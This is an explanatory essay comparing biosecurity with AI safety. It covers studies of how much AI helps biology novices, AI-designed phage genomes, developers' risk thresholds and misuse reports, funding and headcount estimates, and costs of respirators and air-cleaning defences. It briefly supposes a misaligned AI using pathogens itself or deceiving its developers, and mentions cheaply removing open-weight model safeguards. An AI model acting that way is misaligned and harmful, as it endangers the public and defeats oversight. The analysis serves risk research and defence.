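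Scores from different sources may not be directly comparable, because developers don't always use the same questions. Hindustan Times reports that the test has 322 questions, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 279 and leaves out the 172 that require images. The test omits explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam* report treats it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

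A model's score alone doesn't show how much it would help a person. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI helped 57 biology novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Most of the researchers worked at SecureBio or Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47, who could program, did coding tasks either with AI or with only the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

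| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | no figure |

Novices with AI beat those without it on seven of the eight sets, and beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. Overall, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

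The comparison group had the internet and ample time and still got almost everything wrong on the virology test, which is evidence against doubters' claim that chatbots only repeat what a search engine would find. AI's advantage disappeared on Long-Form Virology, a task for which the researchers gave all the participants the key scientific paper. They suspect that this turned a search for information into a reading exercise. If so, much of AI's benefit on the other tasks came from finding the right information and putting it together. The evidence from this task is weak, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of its instructions.

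The comparison with experts probably overstates how well the novices did. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI themselves, so the study doesn't show that a novice with AI would beat an expert with AI. The results for written questions also come from only ten novices, although each answered many questions.

### Why laboratory results are weaker

The two studies used models of the same generation, so the difference in results must come mainly from the tasks and the people.

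In a benchmark question, an expert has already described the problem in technical terms and included the facts that matter, but a novice whose cells are dying has to notice what is wrong and describe it. About 40% of the AI group in the Active Site trial never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also fail to recognise an incomplete answer or know what to ask next.

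Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory than on a test, where one wrong answer doesn't affect the next question. A wrong choice of materials can waste days of work, and completing the whole sequence requires success at every stage. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain. Such overconfidence is especially harmful when people can't check an answer before acting on it.

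Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, possibly because some skills are easier to learn by watching. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

People may also be using the models badly. On a molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model scored 49% alone, but novices with AI scored 25%. Uplift could therefore rise as people learn to use AI, even if the models stay the same. The Active Site trial gives little support for this so far, because participants who used AI more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

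Biosecurity and AI safety are also both concerned with a misaligned AI using pathogens itself. Users' lack of skill offers less protection against this danger, because the AI would not depend on a novice to ask the right questions. It would still need a person or machine to do the physical work. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself or obtained the materials for one.

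Laboratory trials would be the best way to measure how much uplift newer models provide, but they are slow and expensive. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million to create the VCT. The trial also took four people more than a year, during which developers released several new models. Benchmarks are cheap to rerun. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of the biological risk tests in the Anthropic documents it examined, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. As a result, the evidence closest to real laboratory work is about models from mid-2025, while evidence about the newest models comes largely from tests that may overstate how much the models help in practice.

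### Viruses designed by AI

Neither novice study tested whether biological AI models could help experts create new pathogens. In a *Science* paper in August 2026, King and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute published the first complete, working genomes designed with help from AI. They used Evo 1 and Evo 2, which work with DNA sequences much as a chatbot works with text. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the designs became phages that infected and killed *E. coli*.

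This is good evidence that AI can write a whole, working viral genome, but it doesn't show that AI can design a virus that would cause a human pandemic. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) calls the work a warning sign but stresses that the viruses infect bacteria, not people. A pandemic virus must enter human cells, survive the immune system and spread between people. Researchers can quickly learn which phage designs work by checking whether they kill bacteria in a dish, but no such quick test exists for how a virus would spread through a human population.

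The phage experiment also did not test whether a model can combine the traits that would make a pathogen most dangerous, such as high lethality and a long delay before symptoms. It had no comparison group, so it showed a capability but did not measure uplift. Trained scientists chose the goal and did the laboratory work.

The experiment makes it less reassuring that only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced chatbots, because a relatively small model, trained further on suitable biological data, can design new phages. Watching only those companies would therefore miss some of the people who can build such tools.

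### Developers' own findings

Anthropic sets two thresholds for the danger from chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain *known* weapons and use them. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need for a *novel* weapon. Anthropic also analyses novel weapons separately in one of its risk reports. The distinction matters when comparing biosecurity with AI safety because the argument that biological weapons could cause human extinction depends mostly on pathogens worse than those that already exist.

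Anthropic treats several of its models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as having the first kind of ability, but it concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the second threshold. That conclusion rests mostly on experts who worked with the model and judged its ideas, technical advice and sense of strategy. There may have been fewer than ten experts, and only three assessed its help with chemical weapons. Specialists are probably the right judges, but with so few, one or two different opinions could matter a great deal.

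One of the automated tests may also have understated the model's ability. Human participants could spend two to three hours on a biological design problem. The model had two hours and a million tokens (the units of text that developers charge for), which would cost about $50 at a sister model's price. A specialist's time would probably cost several times more, and AI models often do better on difficult problems when they can use more tokens.

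In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons, though they had not proved it. Anthropic's evidence included its own trials, in which novices with AI did notably better at planning how to acquire such weapons. Those results contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The same model was available in the Active Site trial, where the AI group had no clear advantage in completing the laboratory work. The two findings are compatible because writing a plan is more like a computer-based test than like laboratory work.

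A company that tests its own product has an interest in the result. If it finds too much danger, it may have to delay a release or pay for more safeguards, although a frightening result can also be good advertising for the model's abilities. Outside reviewers can reduce this problem if they see the same evidence as the company. SecureBio, which has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, said that for a fuller check an assessor would need all the unpublished data behind the company's judgement and answers to follow-up questions, and could then publish a conclusion. Anthropic gave outside groups a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other dangers, such as autonomous behaviour, but it has disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

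### Disclosed attempts at misuse

Anthropic has also published a 154-page report on misuse of its models, with case studies that involve biological weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes scientific researchers using the company's models to develop such weapons, a stronger claim than Anthropic made. Even so, Anthropic's report is evidence that the users who pose this danger are no longer entirely hypothetical.

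Case studies of this kind can't measure uplift. Nobody knows how far the same people would have got with a search engine or a textbook, and their conversations with a chatbot may not show what they did in a laboratory. Their motives are often unclear too, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask some of the same questions.

As with break-ins by AI agents, the number of disclosed cases depends partly on how hard companies look. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of a non-profit that works on long-term risks, gives a reason to expect few serious attempts: most people don't want to commit terrorism. Those who do rarely have the expertise or resources to build a biological weapon. AI would matter most if it helped that small group, but its members have good reason to avoid a service that monitors them.

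People seeking help with dangerous biology could download an open-weight model and run it privately. RAND found that the open-weight models it tested were roughly as capable as the leading closed ones, and that removing their safeguards was cheap. A developer can't see what people ask a model running on their own computers, so its misuse reports will miss those attempts.

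## Counts of money and people

The neglectedness of biosecurity and AI safety is hard to compare because people differ on what work each includes. Biosecurity is far better funded if it includes everything that helps against disease outbreaks, but AI safety has about six times as many people if only full-time work on the very worst events counts.

### Three boundaries

80,000 Hours has published two estimates of US biosecurity spending in 2019 that differ more than fivefold. One puts biodefence at $17 billion that year and $27 billion in 2026. The other, in Gregory Lewis's *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, is about $3 billion. Lewis added $1.6 billion for biosecurity to $1.6 billion for pandemic preparedness, both from a $14 billion "health security" budget that also covers nuclear and chemical threats. He left out general emergency preparedness, though he thinks some of it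 would help in an outbreak.

The table applies three boundaries to each cause. A dash marks a missing estimate, not a zero.

| Cause | Boundary | Money a year | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Everything related | About $130 billion worldwide (2024); $27 billion in the US (2026) | – |
| Biosecurity | Work aimed at catastrophe | Probably under $10 billion, including about $40 million from foundations | – |
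| Biosecurity | Work aimed at existential risk | – | About 160 full time (2026) |
| AI safety | Everything related | Hundreds of billions, nearly all of it to build AI | – |
| AI safety | Work aimed at catastrophe | – | Probably under 10,000 |
| AI safety | Work aimed at existential risk | Tens of millions in 2020; perhaps $250 million or more now | About 1,000 researchers |

The $130 billion, from an April 2024 estimate that 80,000 Hours cites, is mostly an assumed share of world health spending. The author took that spending to be about $10 trillion a year and assumed that governments devote 1% of it to biosecurity, which gives $100 billion. Companies, universities and foundations make up the rest. The 1% was a rounded-down average of American and British figures, but the American figure was wrong because the author mistook a five-year request for $88.2 billion for a single year's budget.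 After a reader pointed this out, the author called $100 billion an upper limit that might be twice the true figure or more. Halving the $100 billion would still leave a total of about $80 billion, so the mistake matters much less than the choice of what to count.

### What foundations give

An April 2024 estimate put foundations' spending on biosecurity at about $1 billion a year, a figure that Todd also uses. Its author went through the grants and annual reports of more than a hundred foundations, which gave a range of $780 million to $1.6 billion. The author also took 1% of all philanthropy for public health, which gave about $1.3 billion. The work took roughly 40 hours, and the author was about 70% confident that the results were right to within a factor of two or three.

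Four funders provide most of the money: the Wellcome Trust (about $370 million), the Gates Foundation ($330 million), the vaccine coalition CEPI ($180 million) and the Novo Nordisk Foundation ($110 million). Some of this money may be counted twice, since the Gates Foundation also gives to CEPI. The largest areas of funding are rapid vaccine development, disease surveillance and research into how pathogens cause illness.

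Only about $40 million, or 4%, goes to priorities specific to the worst events, such as preventing bioterrorism or developing ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air. Nearly all of that comes from funders connected with effective altruism. Coefficient Giving gave about $30 million a year, Effective Giving, a smaller foundation, gave $10 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, gave $1.7 million. By February 2024, Coefficient Giving's grants database listed $191 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness since the programme began. The $40 million estimate doesn't cover AI safety grants, so it can't show how these funders divide their money between the two causes.

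Worst-case biosecurity depends heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving, which supplied about 70% of the money in this narrow category. Doubling its programme would make the field much less neglected within a year, and ending it would make the field much more neglected. Either change would barely affect the $130 billion total.

The 4% is also a low estimate of the useful share. A wastewater programme that looks for every virus would help against an engineered one, but the author counted it as surveillance and left it out of the 4%. Founders Pledge's donor guide, *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, makes the more careful claim that existing resources do not *prioritise* catastrophic scenarios.

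### Requests and appropriations in the United States

American budget figures need care because a president's request may differ greatly from what Congress approves. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Trump administration proposed halving the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and cutting $361 million, about 36%, from BARDA, the agency that pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies. Congress left the CDC's budget intact and slightly increased BARDA's. It also rejected or softened most of the proposed 2026 cuts to education and research, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026).

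Agencies can also change how they use money after a budget is approved. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. withdrew $500 million from BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines for respiratory viruses, although mRNA technology is one of the fastest ways to make a vaccine against a new pathogen.

The 2027 budget request again proposes cuts. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that prepares for emergencies and includes BARDA, would receive $3.3 billion. According to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*, that is $355 million, or about a tenth, less than Congress approved for 2026. AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026) reports that the plan would end the $240 million Hospital Preparedness Program and move related activities to a CDC programme. CBS News' *Trump's 2027 budget asks Congress for $1.5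 trillion in defense spending* lists a further $5 billion cut to the National Institutes of Health, which funds most American medical research.

A fall in one budget line may also be partly due to bookkeeping. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights* describes a new line for salaries and central costs, so money may move out of one programme's line but stay within the agency.

The government also publishes a third kind of number, an estimate of need. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) covers vaccines, drugs and other medical defences from 2025 to 2029. According to its covering letter, the figures represent "assessed need" and do not replace the president's request. Counting them as spending makes biosecurity look less neglected than it is. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* quotes Prashant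 Yadav, an expert on the supply of medical countermeasures, who argues that responsibility is so scattered that the government can't set clear priorities. If Yadav is right, adding up the agencies' budgets also overstates how much they achieve together.

### How many people work on each cause

In 2026, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team counted about 160 people worldwide whose full-time job was to reduce existential biological risk. The count excludes people who work on biosecurity only part of the time and those whose work helps only a little, such as most vaccine researchers. It includes everyone at organisations that focus on existential risk, whatever their reasons for working there. Only about ten people worked full time on policy for mirror bacteria.

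The field is still small, but it has grown. In 2020 Lewis could name only three main centres that worked explicitly on the worst biological risks. He hoped that a mature field would have room for dozens of people.

Todd estimates that around 1,000 people research AI alignment and control, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend and how to keep them in check if they don't. This number presumably includes staff of AI companies, because Todd's example of such a researcher is Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind. It doesn't include everyone who works on AI's dangers. Todd estimates that tens of people focus on preventing the use of AI to seize power, and says a newcomer would probably be among the first 10,000 people to work on AI risks of any kind.

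The ratio of 1,000 people in AI safety to 160 in biosecurity is rough, because the biosecurity count includes policy staff and organisers while Todd's AI safety figure covers only researchers. Counting the same roles in AI safety would raise the 1,000, but the figure would fall if some of those researchers spend only part of their time on safety. The source of the biosecurity count instead compares it with more than 200 organisations that work on AI safety. Its author got that number by asking an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, and checked it with a colleague. The number of organisations doesn't help much in comparing how many people work on each cause, because organisations vary so much in size.

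### The missing accounts for AI safety

Far fewer estimates exist of spending on AI safety than on biosecurity. AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, and their largest costs are hard to divide between safety and other work. A company may use the same computer chips to train a model and to study its behaviour, and the same engineer may make the model both more useful and safer. The total should also include spending by government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. In the best-known comparison of spending on the two causes, from 2020, Lewis put biosecurity at billions of dollars and AI safety at "$10s of millions" a year. These figures are much too old to use for today's field.

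The headcounts allow a rough estimate of current spending on AI safety. If $40 million a year of foundation money supports most of the 160 people in worst-case biosecurity, each costs about $250,000, which is plausible once offices, equipment and support staff are included. At the same cost per head, 1,000 AI safety researchers would need $250 million a year. The true figure is probably higher, because AI companies pay unusually high salaries and experiments on large models use expensive chips. The calculation also combines a 2024 estimate of money with a 2026 count of people, so it shows little more than that spending on AI safety has grown beyond the tens of millions of dollars of 2020.

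Some work belongs to both causes, such as the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab. Budgets usually list research on the use of AI to make pathogens under AI safety, which makes biosecurity look smaller. Foundations gave only perhaps $1 million to $10 million for this work in 2024, but counting $10 million under one cause instead of the other would change the $40 million total for worst-case biosecurity by a quarter.

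### Why raw totals mislead

General health spending helps against an engineered pandemic. Hospitals, laboratories and vaccine factories would all matter, and an epidemiologist who has spent ten years tracking flu would be useful on the first day. Lewis gives reasons to expect this overlap: ordinary governments care somewhat about the long-term future, the worst pandemics would also kill living voters, and a surveillance system can detect a large outbreak as well as a small one.

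Biodefence spending often does little to reduce the risk of a pandemic, because governments tend to prepare for the last attack. American biodefence spending rose from about $700 million in 2001 to $4 billion in 2002, after the anthrax letters. A congressional investigation in 2021 found that a single anthrax vaccine had taken nearly half of the national stockpile's budget over the previous decade. Anthrax is barely contagious, so these purchases do almost nothing to prevent a pandemic, but they count in full towards total biosecurity spending.

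A cause can also have a large total of money and people while hardly anyone is paid to do one of its important jobs. When Lewis wrote in 2020, the Biological Weapons Convention had about three full-time staff and a smaller budget than a typical branch of McDonald's. The 2018 meeting of its member states had ended a day early for lack of money.

Safety work inside AI companies raises a similar problem. Customers want a model that follows instructions, doesn't invent facts and doesn't delete their files, so a company would pay for much of this research even if nobody worried about catastrophe. Some of it will also help control more capable systems, while other work makes today's product more pleasant to use and reveals nothing about how a system would behave if it could deceive its developers. Outsiders can't tell the two apart from a job title or a budget alone.

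The widest boundary is especially misleading for AI. Most general health spending at least tends to help biosecurity, whereas most of the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on AI each year pay for more powerful systems, which are the source of the danger. Todd compares the number of safety researchers with that investment to show how small the safety effort is. This is a fair way to show the imbalance, but the investment figure can't be used to measure the resources already helping.

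### Lewis's quality-adjusted billion

Lewis deals with this by discounting each kind of spending according to how much it helps. 80,000 Hours reports his estimate that the world spends a "quality-adjusted" total of about $1 billion a year on reducing catastrophic biological risk, most of it through work that mainly serves other purposes.

Lewis pictures each line of spending as an arrow. Its length is the amount of money, and its direction shows what the money achieves. An arrow that points straight at reducing the worst risks counts in full, while one at an angle counts only for the distance it travels in that direction. If Sᵢ is the money spent on activity i, and wᵢ is the good that a dollar of it does compared with a dollar of well-targeted work, the adjusted total is

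Q = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + …

The weights in this example are invented, not Lewis's, though they lead to about the same total.

| Spending | Amount a year | Weight | Adjusted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation grants for worst-case work | $40 million | 100% | $40 million |
| Other foundation grants | $960 million | 10% | $96 million |
| US biodefence | $27 billion | 3% | $810 million |
| All other outbreak spending | $102 billion | 0.1% | $102 million |
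| Total | $130 billion | | About $1.05 billion |

Explicit worst-case work makes up only 4% of the adjusted total in this example, and more than three-quarters comes from US biodefence at a weight of 3%. Nobody has measured that weight. At 1% the total would be about $500 million, and at 10% about $2.9 billion. The adjusted total therefore depends on a judgement about how useful the spending is. It is still better than the raw total, which counts every dollar in full, or the narrow count, which leaves nearly all of them out.

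The method also measures budget changes better than headline figures do. With a weight of 3%, the proposed $355 million cut to ASPR would remove the equivalent of about $11 million of targeted work, around a quarter of what foundations give for such work. The actual loss would depend on which programmes shrank, since hospital preparedness and new vaccines deserve different weights.

Some weights may be negative, which Lewis's arrows can show by pointing backwards. The US National Institutes of Health funded experiments that made a bird flu virus transmissible between mammals, and critics feared that publishing the results would help somebody misuse them. If they were right, that money increased the risk.

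A single total also hides differences between approaches. Returns diminish separately for each kind of work, so spending a billion dollars on vaccine research does not use up the best opportunities to stockpile respirators. Lewis therefore distinguishes between adding money across the existing portfolio, which he calls buying the index, and looking for work that existing programmes miss. He prefers work that steers or complements those programmes, because a few people can have a disproportionate effect by redirecting a small part of a very large budget. Large existing budgets are a sign of crowding, but they also give these people more money to redirect.

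Nobody seems to have done a comparable adjustment for AI safety. If 500 of the 1,000 researchers worked at companies, and half of their effort mainly improved products, the effective number of researchers would be 750. That adjustment changes the comparison with biosecurity much less than the weight given to US biodefence does.

### Why 80,000 Hours and Cotra disagree

80,000 Hours considers AI safety more neglected than biosecurity, even though interest in AI safety has grown rapidly since 2023. It counts the whole field of biosecurity, including public health work that was never about existential risk. By that measure, AI safety is more neglected whether biosecurity receives $130 billion or $80 billion.

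Ajeya Cotra, in contrast, writes in *Ajeya's quick takes* that biology is "a lot more neglected right now". She gives no count, but she is advising people in effective altruism who already work on AI because they fear an existential catastrophe, and the work she suggests includes pathogen detection, sterilisation and stockpiling protective equipment. Her claim makes sense only if she is comparing how many people in each field concentrate on the worst outcomes, and by that standard she is right too.

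| Comparison | Biosecurity | AI safety | More neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government biosecurity against all AI safety, about 2020 | $3.2 billion | Tens of millions | AI safety |
| Quality-adjusted biosecurity against unadjusted AI safety, about 2020 | $1 billion | Tens of millions | AI safety, at least tenfold |
| People focused on existential risk, about 2026 | 160 | 1,000 | Biosecurity, about sixfold |

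Lewis wrote in one article that biosecurity receives much more money than AI safety but is relatively more neglected "at least among those principally concerned with the longterm future".

The second comparison is in principle the closest to what the three-factor framework requires, because it is meant to count everything that reduces the risk. It is also the most out of date. If AI safety now receives $250 million and the adjusted figure for biosecurity is still about $1 billion, the gap has narrowed from at least tenfold to fourfold. If the weight on US biodefence is wrong, the true gap could be half as large or more than twice as large.

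Even the count that favours biosecurity most does not by itself put it ahead of AI safety. Cotra estimates existential risk at 20 to 30% from AI and 1 to 3% from biology. Dividing these estimates by the number of people working on each problem gives 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points of risk per AI safety researcher and 0.006 to 0.019 per biosecurity worker. If the two problems were equally tractable, another person would do more good in AI safety, from slightly more to almost five times as much. Cotra's advice that some people should switch to biosecurity therefore depends on her claim that the work there is more straightforward, so that each person solves a larger share of the problem.

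Money and people can also be scarce to different degrees within one cause. *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, a post on the overlap between AI and biology, reports that people at the frontier of biosecurity have a clear plan and available funding, but too few entrepreneurial people to run large projects. Some of the people who say this are funders who want to recruit, though the field's small headcount supports them. If they are right, biosecurity may be more neglected for a graduate who could run such a project than for a donor, whose money would go unspent until someone was ready to use it.

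## Tests and costs of defences against pandemics

Governments usually prepare for particular diseases, buying a vaccine or drug for each. This works badly against an attacker, who can pick a disease that governments haven't prepared for. In October 2025 Andrew Snyder-Beattie published *The Four Pillars*, a plan based on defences that should work against any pathogen. Any pathogen has to enter people's bodies to harm them, most easily through the lungs. To cause a catastrophe, it also has to spread so widely that somebody looking for it should be able to find it.

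The plan's four pillars are protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and vaccines and drugs that scientists develop once they know the threat. The first three would keep people alive and power stations running until the vaccines and drugs were ready. Snyder-Beattie thinks the first three could be in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. According to 80,000 Hours, his team believes the plan could at least halve the risk of the worst biological catastrophes, but this is the team's judgement, and no supporting calculation has been published.

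The nearest thing to an outside check is a RAND study, *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025). Patel and colleagues examined three threats to the United States: a fast-spreading lethal virus, a silent one that infects much of the population before anyone has symptoms, and a pathogen that persists in the environment. They concluded that physical defences against all three are plausible. But they assumed a nearly worst-case pathogen and a nearly best-case response, in which officials act quickly and most of the public complies. The study therefore tests only whether the defences could work if people carried them out. The study also isn't fully independent. Patel and colleagues acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy, where Snyder-Beattie worked, and comments from Adin Richards and Damon Binder, whose research Snyder-Beattie relied on.

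### Reusable respirators

An elastomeric respirator is a rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. *Elastomeric Respirators for COVID-19* explains that its main advantage over a surgical mask is the seal, because air leaks around the edges of a loose mask. A mask's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside, so a mask with a factor of 100 stops 99% of particles.

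Snyder-Beattie's post compares five kinds of equipment.

| Equipment | Price | Daily cost per person over six months | Protection factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | 5 to 10 cents | 5 to 10 cents | Under 10 |
| Disposable N95 | 50 cents to $1 | 25 to 50 cents | 10 to 100 |
| Elastomeric respirator | $20 to $80 | 10 to 50 cents | 100 to 1,000 or more |
| Powered respirator with a fan | $600 to $2,500 | $5 to $15 | About 10,000 |
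| Sealed suit with its own air supply | $2,000 to $10,000 | $50 to $100 | About 1 million |

Elastomeric respirators protect better than N95s for about the same daily cost, and one set of filters lasts six months. The respirators are also much easier to stockpile. Relias Media's *OSHA proposes a formula for pandemic stockpiles* describes an older proposal from the US workplace safety agency, which calculated that in an influenza pandemic a health worker would need either 480 disposable masks for $240 or one elastomeric respirator and three filters for $40, a sixfold saving. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Snyder-Beattie for 80,000 Hours, guessed at a tenfold or hundredfold saving, but most of that would have to come from the respirators' longer shelf life.

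### What two masks can do

If an infected person and a healthy person both wear respirators with a protection factor of 100 in both directions, only one particle in 10,000 gets from one person's lungs to the other's. Snyder-Beattie thinks this would stop even measles, because a person can breathe out only so many particles. Many older respirators have a valve that releases unfiltered breath, so they protect only the wearer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* names two newer models without this flaw.

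The multiplication is correct while both people keep well-fitting masks on. Suppose two colleagues each wear theirs for 95% of a shift. If they take them off at different times, one mask is always in place, and each person's exposure is still about 900 times lower than without masks. If they take them off together to eat lunch in the same room, exposure is only 20 times lower. Better masks would hardly help then, because nearly all the remaining exposure happens at lunch. The plan therefore depends heavily on where people eat and sleep.

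A twentyfold reduction in exposure may also prevent far fewer than 19 in 20 infections. Patel and colleagues set their requirements with the Wells–Riley model, in which the chance of infection is

1 − e^(−q)

where q is the number of infectious doses a person inhales, and one dose is the amount that would infect about 63% of people. Someone who would inhale ten doses without a mask is almost certain to catch the disease. At a twentieth of that exposure, half a dose, the chance is still 39%. At one ten-thousandth it is 0.1%.

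### Fit and compliance

Snyder-Beattie says the respirator he showed to 80,000 Hours fits 90% of faces at the first attempt, without training. But CDC's *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* still tells managers to find out which models, including reusable ones, their staff have passed a fit test for. If leaks lowered the protection factor of each of two masks from 100 to 10, their combined protection would fall from 10,000 to 100. Beards also break the seal. *Innovating Respirators*, a preprint on equipment for future pandemics, finds that no reusable product yet combines low cost, strong protection, comfort, ease of use and a universal fit, though prototypes exist.

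The respirators also muffle speech, collect condensation and make health workers look frightening to patients. Snyder-Beattie admitted that his team still had to find out how well the respirators fit after eight or ten hours, and that he had never worn one for a full working week.

He expects people to put up with all this if infection means near-certain death, which is reasonable for a disease that people know about and fear. But fear doesn't teach people to take precautions correctly, and even trained staff make mistakes. In the first six weeks of the 2009 influenza pandemic, the CDC identified 35 health workers who had caught the virus at work. According to *As H1N1 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals turn to reusables*, the reasons included poor compliance with infection control and a shortage of N95s. That virus was mild, so this is better evidence about an ordinary pandemic than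 about the worst kind.

### The price of a stockpile

Snyder-Beattie's post gives a target of 30 million respirators for less than $500 million, enough for the Americans who would have to leave home to keep essential services running. That is less than $17 each, below the $20 to $80 in the post's table. The table below shows the total cost at different prices for 30 million American workers and for Wiblin's guess of a billion essential workers worldwide.

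| Price each | 30 million respirators | 1 billion respirators |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $300 million | $10 billion |
| $17 | $510 million | $17 billion |
| $20 | $600 million | $20 billion |
| $50 | $1.5 billion | $50 billion |
| $80 | $2.4 billion | $80 billion |

The target depends on a price cut that had not yet happened. Snyder-Beattie is fairly confident that large orders and cheaper, food-grade silicone could bring the price of a respirator down to $10, and he says some overseas manufacturers already claim to charge under $5. Wiblin paid about $50 for each of his. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommends that the US government start by buying 200,000 for about $10 million, which is also roughly $50 each.

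A budget of $50 billion for a global stockpile would buy a billion respirators at $50 each or five billion at $10. If the respirators lasted 20 years, the stockpile would cost $2.5 billion a year. Snyder-Beattie says that current tests support 20 years, though in his post he claims only "more than 10 years". If they lasted only ten years, the annual cost would double to $5 billion.

The number of workers is also uncertain. Studies that Snyder-Beattie cites estimate that preventing a collapse of American infrastructure would take between 12 and 45 million. Someone also has to store the masks, guard them and get them to the right people. He wants most of the world's critical workers to have one within 24 hours, during an emergency that would affect every region at once. Shipping and warehouse costs could easily matter as much as a difference of a few dollars in the price of a mask.

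### Progress on stockpiles

*Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) used repeated simulations to compare the protective equipment the United States could mobilise quickly with what workers in its most vital sectors would need. It found that demand for sufficiently protective respirators far exceeded the stockpiles. The Center for Health Security's *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies* (2025) argues for adding reusable respirators to the national stockpile. Snyder-Beattie knew of one sizeable government order, from the US Department of Defense.

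ProEquip, a non-profit that Coefficient Giving funds, is trying to stockpile and distribute enough equipment for America's essential workers. It has begun to deal with the officials who run public stockpiles, and a National Academies meeting agenda lists its representative on a panel alongside them. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity staff next want at least three countries, with a combined population of 500 million, to hold enough equipment by the end of 2027 to protect all their critical workers for six months.

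The supply of suitable masks is still fragile. The one Snyder-Beattie demonstrated, which he calls the EM Pro, came out of US government-funded research and appears to belong to the ElastoMaskPro series. AIHA's *NIOSH Grants Request from Reusable Respirators to Rescind One Approval* (2026) reports that the manufacturer of that series voluntarily gave up one of its US approvals in March 2026, so nobody may sell or use respirators with that approval number. The notice gives no reason and concerns only one approval, but a plan to buy 30 million masks still shouldn't rely on one small company.

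### Filters, ultraviolet light and glycol vapour

People have to take their masks off somewhere, and the second pillar would make that safer by cleaning the air. Air filters remove particles, while ultraviolet light and certain vapours destroy the microbes in them. Engineers measure all three methods in equivalent air changes per hour. A device that provides 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour removes or destroys pathogens as fast as replacing all the air in the room 2.5 times an hour would remove them.

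Patel and colleagues recommend that level for every vital workplace, in addition to respirators. How much it helps depends on the ventilation a room already has. In an office that gets one air change an hour, adding 2.5 more lowers the concentration of virus from an infected colleague by a factor of 3.5. In a hospital room that already gets six, the same addition lowers the concentration by a factor of only 1.4. These figures assume that the air mixes evenly, so they overstate the benefit for someone sitting face to face with the infected person.

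Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with a shorter wavelength than ordinary germicidal lamps produce. It damages microbes but barely penetrates human skin, so it can shine in an occupied room. Far-UVC lamps were still expensive by early 2026, and Snyder-Beattie doesn't think anyone could install them everywhere within two years. He includes them in the longer-term plan and wants more studies.

Evidence that far-UVC lamps prevent infections is hard to get. A trial in an office can record who falls ill but not where they caught the disease, because the staff also meet people elsewhere. Researchers have tried to infect volunteers deliberately in controlled settings, but too few caught anything to allow a comparison. No instrument can yet measure live, infectious pathogens in the air as people breathe it. The case for far-UVC therefore depends mostly on laboratory measurements of how fast it kills microbes.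 Landlords also have little financial incentive to install the lamps, because a landlord who pays for clean air gets little of the benefit.

Glycol vapour is the cheapest of these options and the quickest to deploy. Propylene glycol, which theatres use in fog machines, and triethylene glycol seem to kill microbes by drying them out and disrupting their membranes, at concentrations too low to see. Because the natural gas industry uses so much triethylene glycol, American production is large enough to continuously treat all the country's industrial floor space and some of its homes. People could spread the vapour with humidifiers or by hanging up a wet towel.

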